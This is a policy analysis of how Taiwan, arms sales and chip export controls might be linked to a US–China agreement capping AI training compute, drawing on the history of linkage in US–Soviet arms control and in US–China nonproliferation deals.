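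Delaying arms sales is an unusually convenient concession because the president does not have to announce it, admit that it is a concession, or ask Congress. Glaser and Munk count the present delay as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015, and write that worries about losing Beijing's cooperation often motivated them. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, said in August that the arms package would go to Congress soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect it (Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026)). ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that the White House was still holding the package when Trump met Xi in November.

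A formal limit would be much harder to grant. The Taiwan Relations Act requires the president and Congress to decide which arms to sell based only on Taiwan's needs. A president who agreed to a ceiling in return for Chinese restraint on AI would be basing the decision on something else, and members of Congress would point this out. But the law gives them little power to make a president sell. An American negotiator could therefore offer to delay sales but could hardly put a ceiling into a binding agreement.

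Delaying arms sales also becomes less useful as a concession over time. Glaser and Munk argue that Beijing takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. After a year without a sale, Chinese officials would regard that as normal. Washington would then have to bargain for permission to resume sales it had always made, and could no longer offer the pause in return for anything new. Glaser and Munk recommend releasing a small batch of weapons soon, partly to prevent this.

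### A promise not to fight

A treaty bound the United States to defend Taiwan until the start of 1980. Since then its official policy has been to leave open whether it would fight for the island. Officials call this strategic ambiguity. It is meant to discourage Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence, since neither can be sure what the United States would do. The Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to keeping the capacity to resist force against the island, but not to using that capacity. President Biden said several times that the United States would fight for Taiwan, but American officials insisted that the policy had not changed.

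Xi is not known to have asked the United States to promise to stay out of a war over Taiwan. The closest he has come in public reports was in May, when he asked Trump whether the United States would defend the island. Trump told reporters that he had answered, "I don't talk about that". Xi may have been testing him, and Trump's other remarks that week were probably more useful to Beijing than a direct answer. Trump stressed that Taiwan was 59 miles from China and 9,500 miles from the United States, and said that a war so far away was the last thing his country needed.

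Even if Trump were willing, the promise would be worth little in exchange for an AI limit. Beijing could not verify it before a crisis over Taiwan, and a new president could drop it without notice. It would also make war more likely if Chinese leaders believed it and turned out to be wrong, which would undercut an AI limit meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe. American allies in Asia would have to assume that Washington might trade away its commitments to them too.

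### Control of the factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors that Nvidia designs, along with most of the world's other advanced chips. There is no public record of Beijing asking Washington for control of TSMC's factories or a share of their output. Such a request would be awkward, because Beijing claims the whole island and would be asking a foreign government for something it says is already China's.

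Trump told Fox that he would like everyone making chips in Taiwan to move to America, and that he expected the United States to have 40 to 50 percent of the world's chip business by the end of his term. Taiwan's government cites its chip factories as a reason for the United States to protect the island. A senior Taiwanese diplomat said in September that arming Taiwan so that it could keep supplying the world with semiconductors was in the American national interest (AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)).

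Aidan Powers-Riggs argues in the DigiChina forum that Trump cannot reduce support for Taiwan without endangering America's own AI ambitions. That risk is a stronger obstacle than the law. A government that wants an AI limit because it fears losing control of the technology would not let its rival take over the place where most of the hardware is made. Seizing the factories might not help Beijing much, since they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and the suppliers would stop deliveries.

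### Would Beijing make Taiwan part of the deal?

There is good evidence that Beijing ties Taiwan to the rest of its relationship with the United States. According to the Chinese account of their September meeting, Xi told Trump that handling Taiwan carefully would lay a solid foundation for "strategic cooperation" between the two countries. Cooperation on AI is one of the few things that phrase could cover. China also broke off other talks with the United States in 2022 and 2024 because of Taiwan. At the May summit, Xi apparently spent far more time with Trump discussing Taiwan than technology. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls had not come up, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

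Trump has also made linkage easier by calling arms sales a negotiating chip. That told Beijing it could bargain over them, and Chinese negotiators would be foolish not to try. In a TPT broadcast before the May summit, Ely Ratner, a former Pentagon official, objected that the United States should not negotiate these sales with Beijing.

But Beijing may hesitate to include Taiwan in an AI deal, because it regards Taiwan as a domestic matter and a foreign government could end the deal. If China accepted inspections of its data centres in return for Washington saying that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, it would be treating the American position as something it had to bargain for. Chinese officials insist that the three communiqués already oblige Washington to take that position. They might also worry that, after a dispute about data centres, Washington would cancel its side of the bargain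 and begin to support independence.

The events of 2026 support this view to some extent. In September, China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel without getting the wording Xi had asked for the same day. After the $11 billion arms package of December 2025, Beijing sanctioned 20 American defence companies but still received Trump five months later. However, the White House was holding back the larger package during every AI discussion this year, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have kept talking about AI if the weapons had gone ahead. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) quotes analysts who expected Washington to hold off on the sale while more summits were due.

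Beijing would probably use Taiwan more as a condition for talking and for continued cooperation than as a concession written into the agreement. The Chinese draft would contain no clause on Taiwan, but Chinese officials would tell American negotiators that a large arms sale to the island during the talks would make progress impossible. The White House would then delay the sale and deny that the talks were the reason.

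That would suit both governments during the talks but cause trouble afterwards. When China suspended arms control talks in 2024, no agreement was in force, so the suspension had little effect. A compute cap, however, depends on continuous inspection. If Beijing expelled the inspectors for two months to protest against an arms sale, about 3,300 Blackwell chips could complete a training run ten times the size of the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues proposed. The two sides would need to agree in advance that inspections would continue during a dispute over Taiwan, and Beijing has never accepted such a rule for any military or security channel.

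### Taiwan's factories inside a compute agreement

Taiwan would come up even if both governments wanted to leave it out. To check a limit on compute, inspectors have to know how many advanced chips exist, and the simplest place to count them is the factory. Suppose Taiwan's TSMC makes a million AI chips in a year, and the United States declares 700,000 of them in its data centres, China 100,000 and other countries 150,000. An inspector would need the factory's total to notice that 50,000 are missing.

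Even a small error in counting wafers, the round slices of silicon on which chips are printed, would matter. A wafer holds about 60 processors of the size used in Blackwell, and each Blackwell chip needs two. If half the processors were defective, 1,000 wafers would still yield 15,000 Blackwell chips, enough to carry out 10^24 operations in about a day. TSMC processes more than a million wafers a month, most of them for phones, cars and other ordinary products, so nobody could detect from outside the factory that 1,000 were missing.

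Even the factory's own records may not show who ends up with a chip. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese company. Inspectors would therefore have to follow chips from the production line through packaging to the buyer, and would need to work on the island for years under somebody's legal authority.

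**Who would sign.** Each possible signatory implies an answer to the question of Taiwan's status.

| Who signs for the factories | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei, under a name that does not suggest a state | World Trade Organization, Pacific fisheries | Beijing would have to accept Taipei as a party |
| Washington, with Taipei's consent | Nuclear inspections since 1971 | Beijing would object to American authority over territory it claims |
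| Beijing, on behalf of all China | China's seat at the United Nations | Taipei would refuse, and Beijing controls none of the factories |
| TSMC, by contract | Company audits for export licences | A contract would not bind other chipmakers or Taiwan's government |

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific admits Taiwan as a "fishing entity", and Taiwan has agreed in writing to follow its rules, including catch limits. China belongs to the same commission. These arrangements show that Beijing can accept Taiwan signing a technical agreement under a suitable name. But China accepted them when it wanted to join the WTO itself and relations across the strait were less hostile. It has since grown stricter about Taiwan's place in international bodies.

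The international inspection of Taiwan's nuclear sites is the closest model for what an AI agreement would need. In December 1971 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States and the government in Taipei agreed that the agency would inspect these sites. A few days later the agency recognised Beijing as the only representative of China and reclassified its relations with Taipei as non-governmental. Beijing has tolerated the agency's continued inspections for more than 50 years. However, Beijing inherited the arrangement and never had to approve it. The inspections also served Beijing's interests, because it did not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons.

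**Who would inspect.** Chinese officials could not enter TSMC's factories without Taipei's permission, and Taipei would almost certainly refuse. It would fear espionage, and letting Beijing's officials exercise authority on the island would be a political disaster for any Taiwanese government. Taipei would accept American inspectors more readily, but Beijing would then rely on its rival for the most important number in the agreement. An international agency would be the natural compromise. Beijing wants the UN to lead on AI, and in a UN body it could insist that documents refer to "Taiwan, China", as the IAEA does. Taipei dislikes that label but has put up with it for nuclear inspections. The agency could also limit what it learned by counting finished wafers, and it could report only totals to each government.

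Two governments already control where TSMC's advanced chips go. Washington does so because the factories use American technology, and in November 2024, after the Huawei discovery, it ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced AI chips. Taiwan has its own licensing system and added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. An AI agreement would need someone to decide whether a shipment would take a country over its allowance. If Washington decided, Beijing would be accepting American control of Chinese imports by treaty. If Taipei decided, Beijing would be asking permission from a government it does not recognise. A joint US–Chinese office could decide instead, but Taipei would object that two foreign powers were running its largest industry.

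Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the AI 2040 scenario for treating Taiwan and other chipmaking countries as side issues, and expects them to bargain over sovereignty, exemptions and security guarantees. In return for its cooperation, Taiwan would probably ask for the delayed weapons, a clearer American commitment to defend it, or a seat in the talks under its own name. Beijing would object to all three. Washington could find that the concessions it needs to make to Taipei to verify the limit would stop Beijing from signing it.

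The two governments could avoid some of this by leaving Taiwan out of the agreement's text. Washington could take responsibility for every chip that an American company designs, wherever it is made, and require Nvidia and its competitors to report what they order from TSMC and where they sell it. Beijing could do the same for chips that Chinese companies design. Neither government would need Taipei's signature, and American officials could arrange factory visits under their existing export rules. Beijing would have to trust American reporting, though it could compare the figures with its own intelligence. This would be weaker than neutral inspection at the factories, but it would let Beijing sign without conceding anything about Taiwan's status.

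The problem will shrink if chipmaking moves to the United States. Taiwan's economics ministry has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment there since 2020. But Taiwan restricts TSMC from taking its most advanced processes abroad, as Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in the DigiChina forum, so any agreement reached in the next few years would have to count chips that only factories in Taiwan can make.

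## How linkage shaped US–Soviet arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over nuclear weapons for three decades, and one side or the other usually tried to link the talks to something else. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what each side demanded with what it accepted. Some demands linked one kind of weapon to another, while others linked weapons to trade or to Soviet conduct in places such as Afghanistan. A Chinese demand for chips would resemble both kinds, since chips are commercial goods and also what inspectors would count.

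### The test ban of 1963

Until March 1959 Washington and London would accept a ban on nuclear tests only as part of a general disarmament agreement, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By 1963 Moscow was the side seeking a linked agreement. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the rival military alliances in Europe, but left it unclear whether he would sign one without the other. An American official reviewing these events that August wrote that Khrushchev had linked the two "ambiguously", according to *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

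The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev suggested further measures, such as a freeze on military budgets, but did not press for the pact. Harriman concluded that Khrushchev would accept the ban without it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, was more stubborn. On 17 July he said that how optimistic the joint press statements were would depend on progress towards a pact. Harriman replied that a pact would have to protect Western access to West Berlin and provide for control posts against surprise attack, and Gromyko objected that these were different subjects. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that night, Harriman worried that Moscow might hold up the test ban to get its pact.

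Five days later Gromyko was still asking for the test ban and a non-aggression pact together. Harriman told him that the Western delegations had authority to negotiate only a test ban and could not settle matters without consulting their allies (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). Washington regarded Soviet acceptance of the ban as firm. It told Harriman to remove any words from the closing communiqué that committed the United States to a pact (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State*). In the final communiqué, the delegations promised to consult their allies about continuing the discussion (American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations*, 1963). Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy to ask for the pact again, but he never got it.

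Khrushchev was therefore willing to drop the pact, as Harriman found when he refused it. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to sign the treaty anyway to isolate China, whose leaders would reject it. The treaty also required few concessions from Khrushchev. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how he had offered two or three inspections a year when Washington wanted eight to ten. He withdrew even that offer on 15 July, and the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

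### Nixon, Kissinger and SALT I

President Nixon took office in January 1969 and, with his national security adviser Henry Kissinger, made linkage a deliberate policy. Kissinger told a Soviet contact that the new administration wanted progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to talks on strategic arms, the long-range weapons each country could use to strike the other, according to a record of the conversation in a University of North Texas web archive. In February Nixon put the point more gently to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, saying that he would not make agreement on one issue a condition for agreement on another, but that progress in one area was bound to affect the rest. The next day Kissinger wrote to Nixon, "we have the 'linkage.' Our problem is how to play it", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on Dobrynin's visit.

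Nixon and Kissinger applied linkage loosely. By June 1969 Washington had offered to start arms talks, although its discussions with Moscow about Vietnam and the Middle East had only begun. Kissinger (1969) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* that Dobrynin complimented him on having moved one step at a time. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November, before either conflict was settled.

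Moscow then tried the same method. When Nixon wanted a summit in 1970, Dobrynin raised the Middle East, Southeast Asia and a conference on European security. Kissinger regarded these as Soviet "prices" for the meeting, according to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), which State Department historians wrote from department records. Nixon thought Moscow was asking too much and waited.

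The main linkage within the talks was between defensive and offensive weapons. In December 1970 Moscow proposed a treaty that limited only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Nixon would not sign unless Moscow also froze its fast-growing offensive missile force. The two are connected because a country that expects to face good defences builds more missiles to get through them. Nixon's leverage was Safeguard, an American ABM system that was still mostly a plan and had many opponents in Congress. In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use White House recordings to show that he had to persuade senators to support a weapon he was ready to bargain away.

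Kissinger also linked SALT to Berlin. Moscow badly wanted an agreement on the status of West Berlin, and Kissinger was prepared to stall the Berlin talks until SALT progressed, even if the delay brought down the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt. In May 1971 Moscow agreed to limit defensive and offensive weapons at the same time. The Berlin agreement followed in September. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Moscow and signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles, which together became known as SALT I.

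This is the strongest case in the Soviet record for linkage as a way of getting an agreement, although much of the evidence comes from the two men who designed the policy. Nixon thought the Soviet leaders had other reasons to settle, including economic trouble and their quarrel with China. Moscow also did not stop the talks over every American provocation. Two weeks before the summit, Nixon mined the harbour of Haiphong, through which Soviet ships supplied North Vietnam, and Brezhnev still received him. Xi similarly met Trump three days after the November chip rule.

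### Grain, credits and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

Apart from the arms agreements, Moscow's aims for the 1972 summit look much like Beijing's aims now. Nixon's staff listed the Soviet aims for him in the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*. Soviet leaders wanted American machinery and advanced technology, loans to pay for them, an end to export controls, and most-favoured-nation status, which meant paying the same tariffs as most other countries. The staff thought the motives were partly practical and partly pride. Soviet leaders found the trade "discrimination" obnoxious and wanted Washington to end it as a sign that it accepted them as an equal superpower. Chinese officials make both the practical complaint and the complaint about status when they talk about containment.

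The staff wanted to use this appetite without admitting it, since the Soviets resisted direct linkage. They scheduled the economic agreements for the end of the summit so that Nixon could use them as an unspoken "carrot" in the political talks of the first days. He would offer a three-year grain deal worth $750 million, up to $500 million in credit, and a promise to ask Congress for the lower tariffs. If the week went well, he could improve the terms, for instance by making Moscow immediately eligible for a $150 million loan for a truck factory on the Kama River.

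This probably did not secure the missile limits, because the two sides had settled their outline a year earlier. Trade probably did more to give Brezhnev a stake in good relations generally. That summer, Soviet buyers bought so much subsidised American wheat that critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, complained about it. A trade agreement followed in October.

The tariffs needed a vote in Congress, and the plan failed there. In August 1972 Moscow had begun charging people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews, large sums for their education. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that would deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president did not want this link. Soviet leaders nevertheless began to give way, first granting exemptions from the charge and then shelving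 it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

Kissinger then worked out assurances on emigration that Jackson could accept, and Jackson publicised them. On 18 December 1974 Moscow published a private letter from Gromyko rejecting that account of what his government had promised. According to Dobrynin's record, Kissinger was furious that nobody had warned him and said that publishing the letter mid-debate could defeat the trade bill (University of Maryland digital archive). In the same weeks Senator Adlai Stevenson III, angry about Soviet behaviour during the 1973 Middle East war, added a cap on American credits. The trade act became law on 3 January 1975, and Moscow repudiated the 1972 trade agreement within two weeks (JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975)).

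According to JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, Jackson said the cap on credits, which ended Soviet hopes of American money for Siberian oil and gas, was to blame. He had a motive to prefer that explanation, since the other was his own amendment, but both probably mattered. Moscow had been willing to let more people leave as long as it could do so quietly, and it then learned that Congress would add a new condition after Moscow had met the old one. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

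Arms control talks continued after the trade agreement collapsed. The Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) had set the next round of missile talks for January 1975 in Geneva, and the negotiators met there that month although the trade agreement had only just failed. The arms agreements did not include tariffs or credits, so neither side had to decide whether losing the trade agreement released it from them. Moscow had protected itself on its wartime debt to the United States. It had promised to repay part of the debt but made most of the payments depend on lower tariffs, and it stopped paying when Congress refused to lower them. If Washington offered China chip relief that Congress could block, a Chinese negotiator might want a similar clause, with the AI limit taking effect in stages as the chips or machines arrived.

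### Forward-based aircraft and Vladivostok

American aircraft in Europe and on carriers could drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators argued from the start of SALT that these "forward-based systems" should count towards the American total, because any weapon that could reach Soviet territory was strategic. Washington replied that the aircraft were there to defend its allies. The 1972 freeze excluded the aircraft, but it left Moscow with about 2,350 missile launchers to America's 1,700, which made the exclusion easier for the Soviets to accept.

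Congress objected to that imbalance and demanded equal totals in the next agreement. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Brezhnev gave up both the numerical advantage and the demand on forward-based aircraft, which the State Department's historians describe as significant Soviet concessions.

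Brezhnev got something in return for his concessions. Washington stopped insisting on cuts in the largest Soviet missiles, which worried its planners more than any others, and the ceiling was high enough for Moscow to keep nearly everything it had. The ceiling also now counted bombers, in which the United States was well ahead. Ford also agreed to count each ballistic missile with a range above 700 kilometres as a launcher, and told Brezhnev that this would seriously limit American use of such systems, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Brezhnev was also generous because he wanted to start well with a president who had been in office for three months.

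The concessions Moscow received thus concerned weapons. But the two governments then spent years arguing over whether a new Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles fell under the ceiling, and Soviet negotiators returned to the issue of forward-based aircraft in the 1980s. A limit on compute would raise a similar question, because American companies run large data centres in allied countries and Beijing could reasonably ask Washington to count them.

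### SALT II and Afghanistan

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the treaty that grew out of Vladivostok, in June 1979. It was already in trouble in the Senate, where 19 senators had signed a letter setting out serious concerns, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate but maintained that the treaty was still in America's interest (American Presidency Project, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary*, 1980). He also restricted grain sales and, in his *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, announced delays to new consulates and to most of the exchanges then under discussion.

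Kissinger had held back things Moscow wanted, such as a Berlin agreement, whereas Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by putting off SALT II, a treaty he believed was good for the United States. Moscow kept its troops in Afghanistan for nine more years. According to a press report in the CIA's files, some in Washington thought the treaty was already moribund before the invasion. The Senate never voted on it, though both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

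Nobody had demanded a link between SALT II and Afghanistan, but Carter had to accept that senators would not vote for an agreement with a government that had just invaded its neighbour. A Chinese attack on Taiwan, or perhaps only a blockade, would very likely stop Congress from approving a pending AI limit, even if the negotiators had agreed in writing to keep the two issues separate.

### Reykjavik and the untied package

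In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev met President Ronald Reagan at Reykjavik and offered to halve both countries' strategic weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted Reagan to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defence partly based in space, to the laboratory for ten years. Gorbachev insisted on the whole package. Reagan would not accept the limit on SDI, and they left without an agreement.

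Gorbachev's logic was the same as Nixon's in 1971, with the roles reversed. If one side cut its missiles while the other built a shield, each missile destroyed would make the shield more effective. But Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, that Gorbachev's package was aimed at "killing" SDI. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, summarises a conversation in Moscow early in 1987. A group of American visitors argued that the two sides would make no further progress unless they negotiated each issue separately. The group included Kissinger, who had himself used linkage under Nixon.

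Gorbachev had his own reasons for untying the package. According to a Politburo record translated by the National Security Archive, he told his colleagues that the Americans would welcome a sharp Soviet refusal, because they could blame Moscow and gain time to develop SDI. He thought nothing would impress opinion abroad more than untying the package and offering to cut a thousand of the most powerful Soviet missiles. At the end of February he announced that Moscow would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles.

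The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and, for the first time, let each side's inspectors into the other's missile sites. Moscow gave up about 1,850 missiles and Washington about 850. Gorbachev also conceded the Oka, or SS-23, a new missile that his generals wanted to keep, and he got no limit on SDI. But the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, so it was worth having to Moscow even without the rest of the package.

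Moscow kept the link between strategic weapons and missile defence for another two years. When it signed a treaty in 1991 to cut those weapons, it attached a declaration that it might withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Beijing could do something similar if it failed to get chip relief into the text of an agreement. It could declare that the limit would lapse if Washington tightened its chip controls. The declaration would need no American signature, and every later administration would still know that a new rule might end the limit.

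### Which link a demand for chips resembles

| Link | Who wanted it | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban and non-aggression pact | Moscow | Political | Moscow signed without the pact |
| Arms talks and progress on Vietnam and the Middle East | Washington | Regional conduct | Washington settled for discussions |
| Missile defence and offensive missiles, 1971 | Washington | Within arms control | Moscow accepted |
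| Lower tariffs and emigration | Congress | Trade and human rights | The trade agreement collapsed, and arms talks went on |
| Equal totals and forward-based aircraft | Moscow | Within arms control | Moscow gave way for other terms on weapons |
| SALT II and Afghanistan | Washington | Regional conduct | The Senate never voted |
| Missile cuts and limits on SDI | Moscow | Within arms control | It blocked a deal in 1986, and Moscow dropped it in 1987 |

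Moscow made three of these demands and eventually signed an agreement without getting any of them. That should make an American negotiator sceptical when Beijing calls a demand essential. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of signed treaties leaves out negotiations that failed when neither side would drop its demand. In 1963, for example, the two sides failed to reach a complete ban on nuclear tests because they could not agree on inspections.

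A request for chips is closest in content to what the Soviet Union asked for in 1972. Both reflect a practical need for American technology and resentment of a policy of denying it, and in both cases Congress can spoil the deal. If that were the only similarity, the Soviet record would be encouraging, because Washington and Moscow handled trade and arms control in parallel, and the arms agreements outlasted the trade agreement.

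Unlike grain, which did not change the balance of missiles, chips would be part of what was being limited, as missile defence was in 1971 and 1986. Beijing could also borrow Gorbachev's argument and say that accepting a cap would be reckless while American controls kept it behind in the hardware it would need if the cap failed. If the Chinese government believed this, it would find the demand harder to drop than Khrushchev found his pact.

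Gorbachev could separate medium-range missiles from his arms control package because a treaty on them made sense whether or not SDI worked. A ban on certain uses of AI, or an agreement not to train models for designing biological weapons, might be separable from chips in the same way. A general cap on training compute probably would not be.

### Parity and dependence

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States, and each side stood to gain from stopping the other. Equal limits then required both to give something up. China is well behind in chips, so its position is closer to Khrushchev's in 1963 than to Brezhnev's. Khrushchev refused inspectors partly to hide Soviet weakness, but he could still sign a test ban because it left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspection. Chinese leaders may be similarly reluctant to let foreigners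 count the chips in their data centres. The tests banned in 1963 could be detected from abroad, but there is no comparable way to detect an AI training run.

The Soviet Union also built its own missiles. American credits and machinery could modernise its factories, but it could make warheads without them, so Washington could offer trade without adding much to the forces it was trying to limit. Some trade still helped the Soviet military. American officials complained in 1980 that the Soviet army in Afghanistan was using trucks from the Kama River plant, which had been built partly with American equipment. With chips, there is hardly any separation between the trade on offer and the AI capabilities being limited, and a concession large enough to interest Beijing would also be large enough to affect the balance of those capabilities.

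The United States also depends on Chinese exports. When Congress undermined the US–Soviet trade agreement in 1975, Moscow could cancel it and stop paying an old debt, but few Americans noticed. If Congress undermined a deal on chips, Beijing could stop exporting rare earths, which would affect American carmakers and arms manufacturers within weeks.

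## How linkage shaped US–China agreements

Moscow asked for American technology during its arms talks, but the agreements did not include it. Washington has several times given China access to technology in return for a security promise, by lifting sanctions or resuming licences. China has also made promises without getting anything in return, and has broken off talks over unrelated disputes. An AI limit could follow any of these patterns.

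### Three promises about missiles

In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies that had sent missile technology to Pakistan. The sanctions stopped American companies from selling China satellites and supercomputers. Washington wanted Beijing to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), voluntary guidelines under which 18 countries then restricted exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms, the estimated weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen confirmed in a letter of February 1992 that China would follow the guidelines, and on 23 March Washington lifted the sanctions "in return", according to the government news report *US Lifts Missile Sanctions on China* (Morse 1992).

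The promise lasted about eight months. American officials later concluded that China had shipped parts for its M-11 missile to Pakistan in November 1992, two months after Bush agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, thought the shipment might have been Beijing's answer to the F-16s. If so, a dispute over Taiwan undid a promise that Washington had obtained through concessions on satellites. Chinese officials denied breaking the promise, but refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the F-16 sale.

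President Clinton imposed new sanctions in August 1993, which the State Department estimated would affect $400 million to $500 million of trade a year (Scherr and Dybvik, 1993, *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal*). Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu replied that the 1992 promise was "predicated on" the removal of the earlier sanctions and that China would now reconsider it, the Indian news agency PTI reported. After signing an AI limit, Beijing could respond the same way to a new chip rule, even if the agreement contained no such condition.

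The two governments also disagreed about whether the M-11 fell under the guidelines. It carried 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, so Beijing considered it below the threshold. Washington replied that the same missile would fly more than 300 kilometres with a load of 500 kilograms. In October 1994 China accepted this principle, which the negotiators called inherent capability. It agreed to stop exporting such missiles once Washington had waived the 1993 sanctions, according to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994). Wolfsthal found the deal otherwise identical to the first one. Washington had made concessions twice for nearly the same promise, though the second version defined the covered missiles better. A compute cap would need a similarly careful definition. If a developer trained a model to just under 10^24 operations, stopped, and resumed a month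 later, the agreement would have to count both runs as one.

China's help then seems to have moved from missiles to the means of making them. According to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002), a report for Congress, American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory. The State Department told senators that Beijing had accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the parts and machinery the guidelines cover.

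In November 2000 Beijing promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of controlled exports "at an early date". Within an hour, Washington waived sanctions for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, introduced these steps with the words "in exchange", according to *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000). An administration official said that "the more specific we can get with China, the better it is" (Scoblic, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, 2000).

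China's promise to publish a list had no deadline. Early in 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components, and in September Washington sanctioned the company and stopped satellite exports again. Beijing published the list in August 2002, 21 months after promising it and two months before President Jiang Zemin was due to visit President George W. Bush's ranch in Texas.

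### Nuclear trade with Iran

China did better at keeping its promise on nuclear trade with Iran. In 1985 the United States and China had signed an agreement that would let American companies sell China nuclear power technology, but Congress required the president to certify China's conduct first, and no president had done so. American companies hoped for contracts worth billions of dollars.

The United States negotiated for two years and allowed nuclear cooperation with China only after China had acted. In May 1996, to avoid sanctions for selling Pakistan equipment used to enrich uranium, China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. In September 1997 it issued rules on nuclear exports, and in October it joined a committee of nuclear exporters. On 29 October, the day Jiang met Clinton in Washington, China promised in writing to begin no new nuclear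 cooperation with Iran and to finish only two existing projects, a small research reactor and a factory for nuclear fuel casings. Clinton signed the certification required for US nuclear cooperation with China in January 1998, and Congress's review ended in March (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

The promise was confidential because Chinese officials did not want to name another country in public, though members of Congress could read it. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997), a reporter asked why Washington had not also demanded progress on human rights. An official replied that the law required good conduct on nuclear matters, and that adding other conditions would "move the goalpost". In Haas's terms, this was substantive linkage because Washington offered nuclear technology in exchange for restraint in nuclear trade.

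US officials thought they had persuaded Beijing that helping Iran was dangerous, and had also made it choose between nuclear trade with Iran and nuclear trade with the United States. Both motives could apply to AI. Chinese leaders might share Washington's fear of the most dangerous systems and still expect something in return for restricting them.

Early in 1998, American officials learned that a Chinese company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in processing uranium. Beijing stopped the sale after Washington protested. American intelligence agencies reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise, but they dropped that wording in February 2001. China had also cancelled a plant that would have prepared Iranian uranium for enrichment, but it had already given Iran the blueprint, and Iran later built the plant itself.

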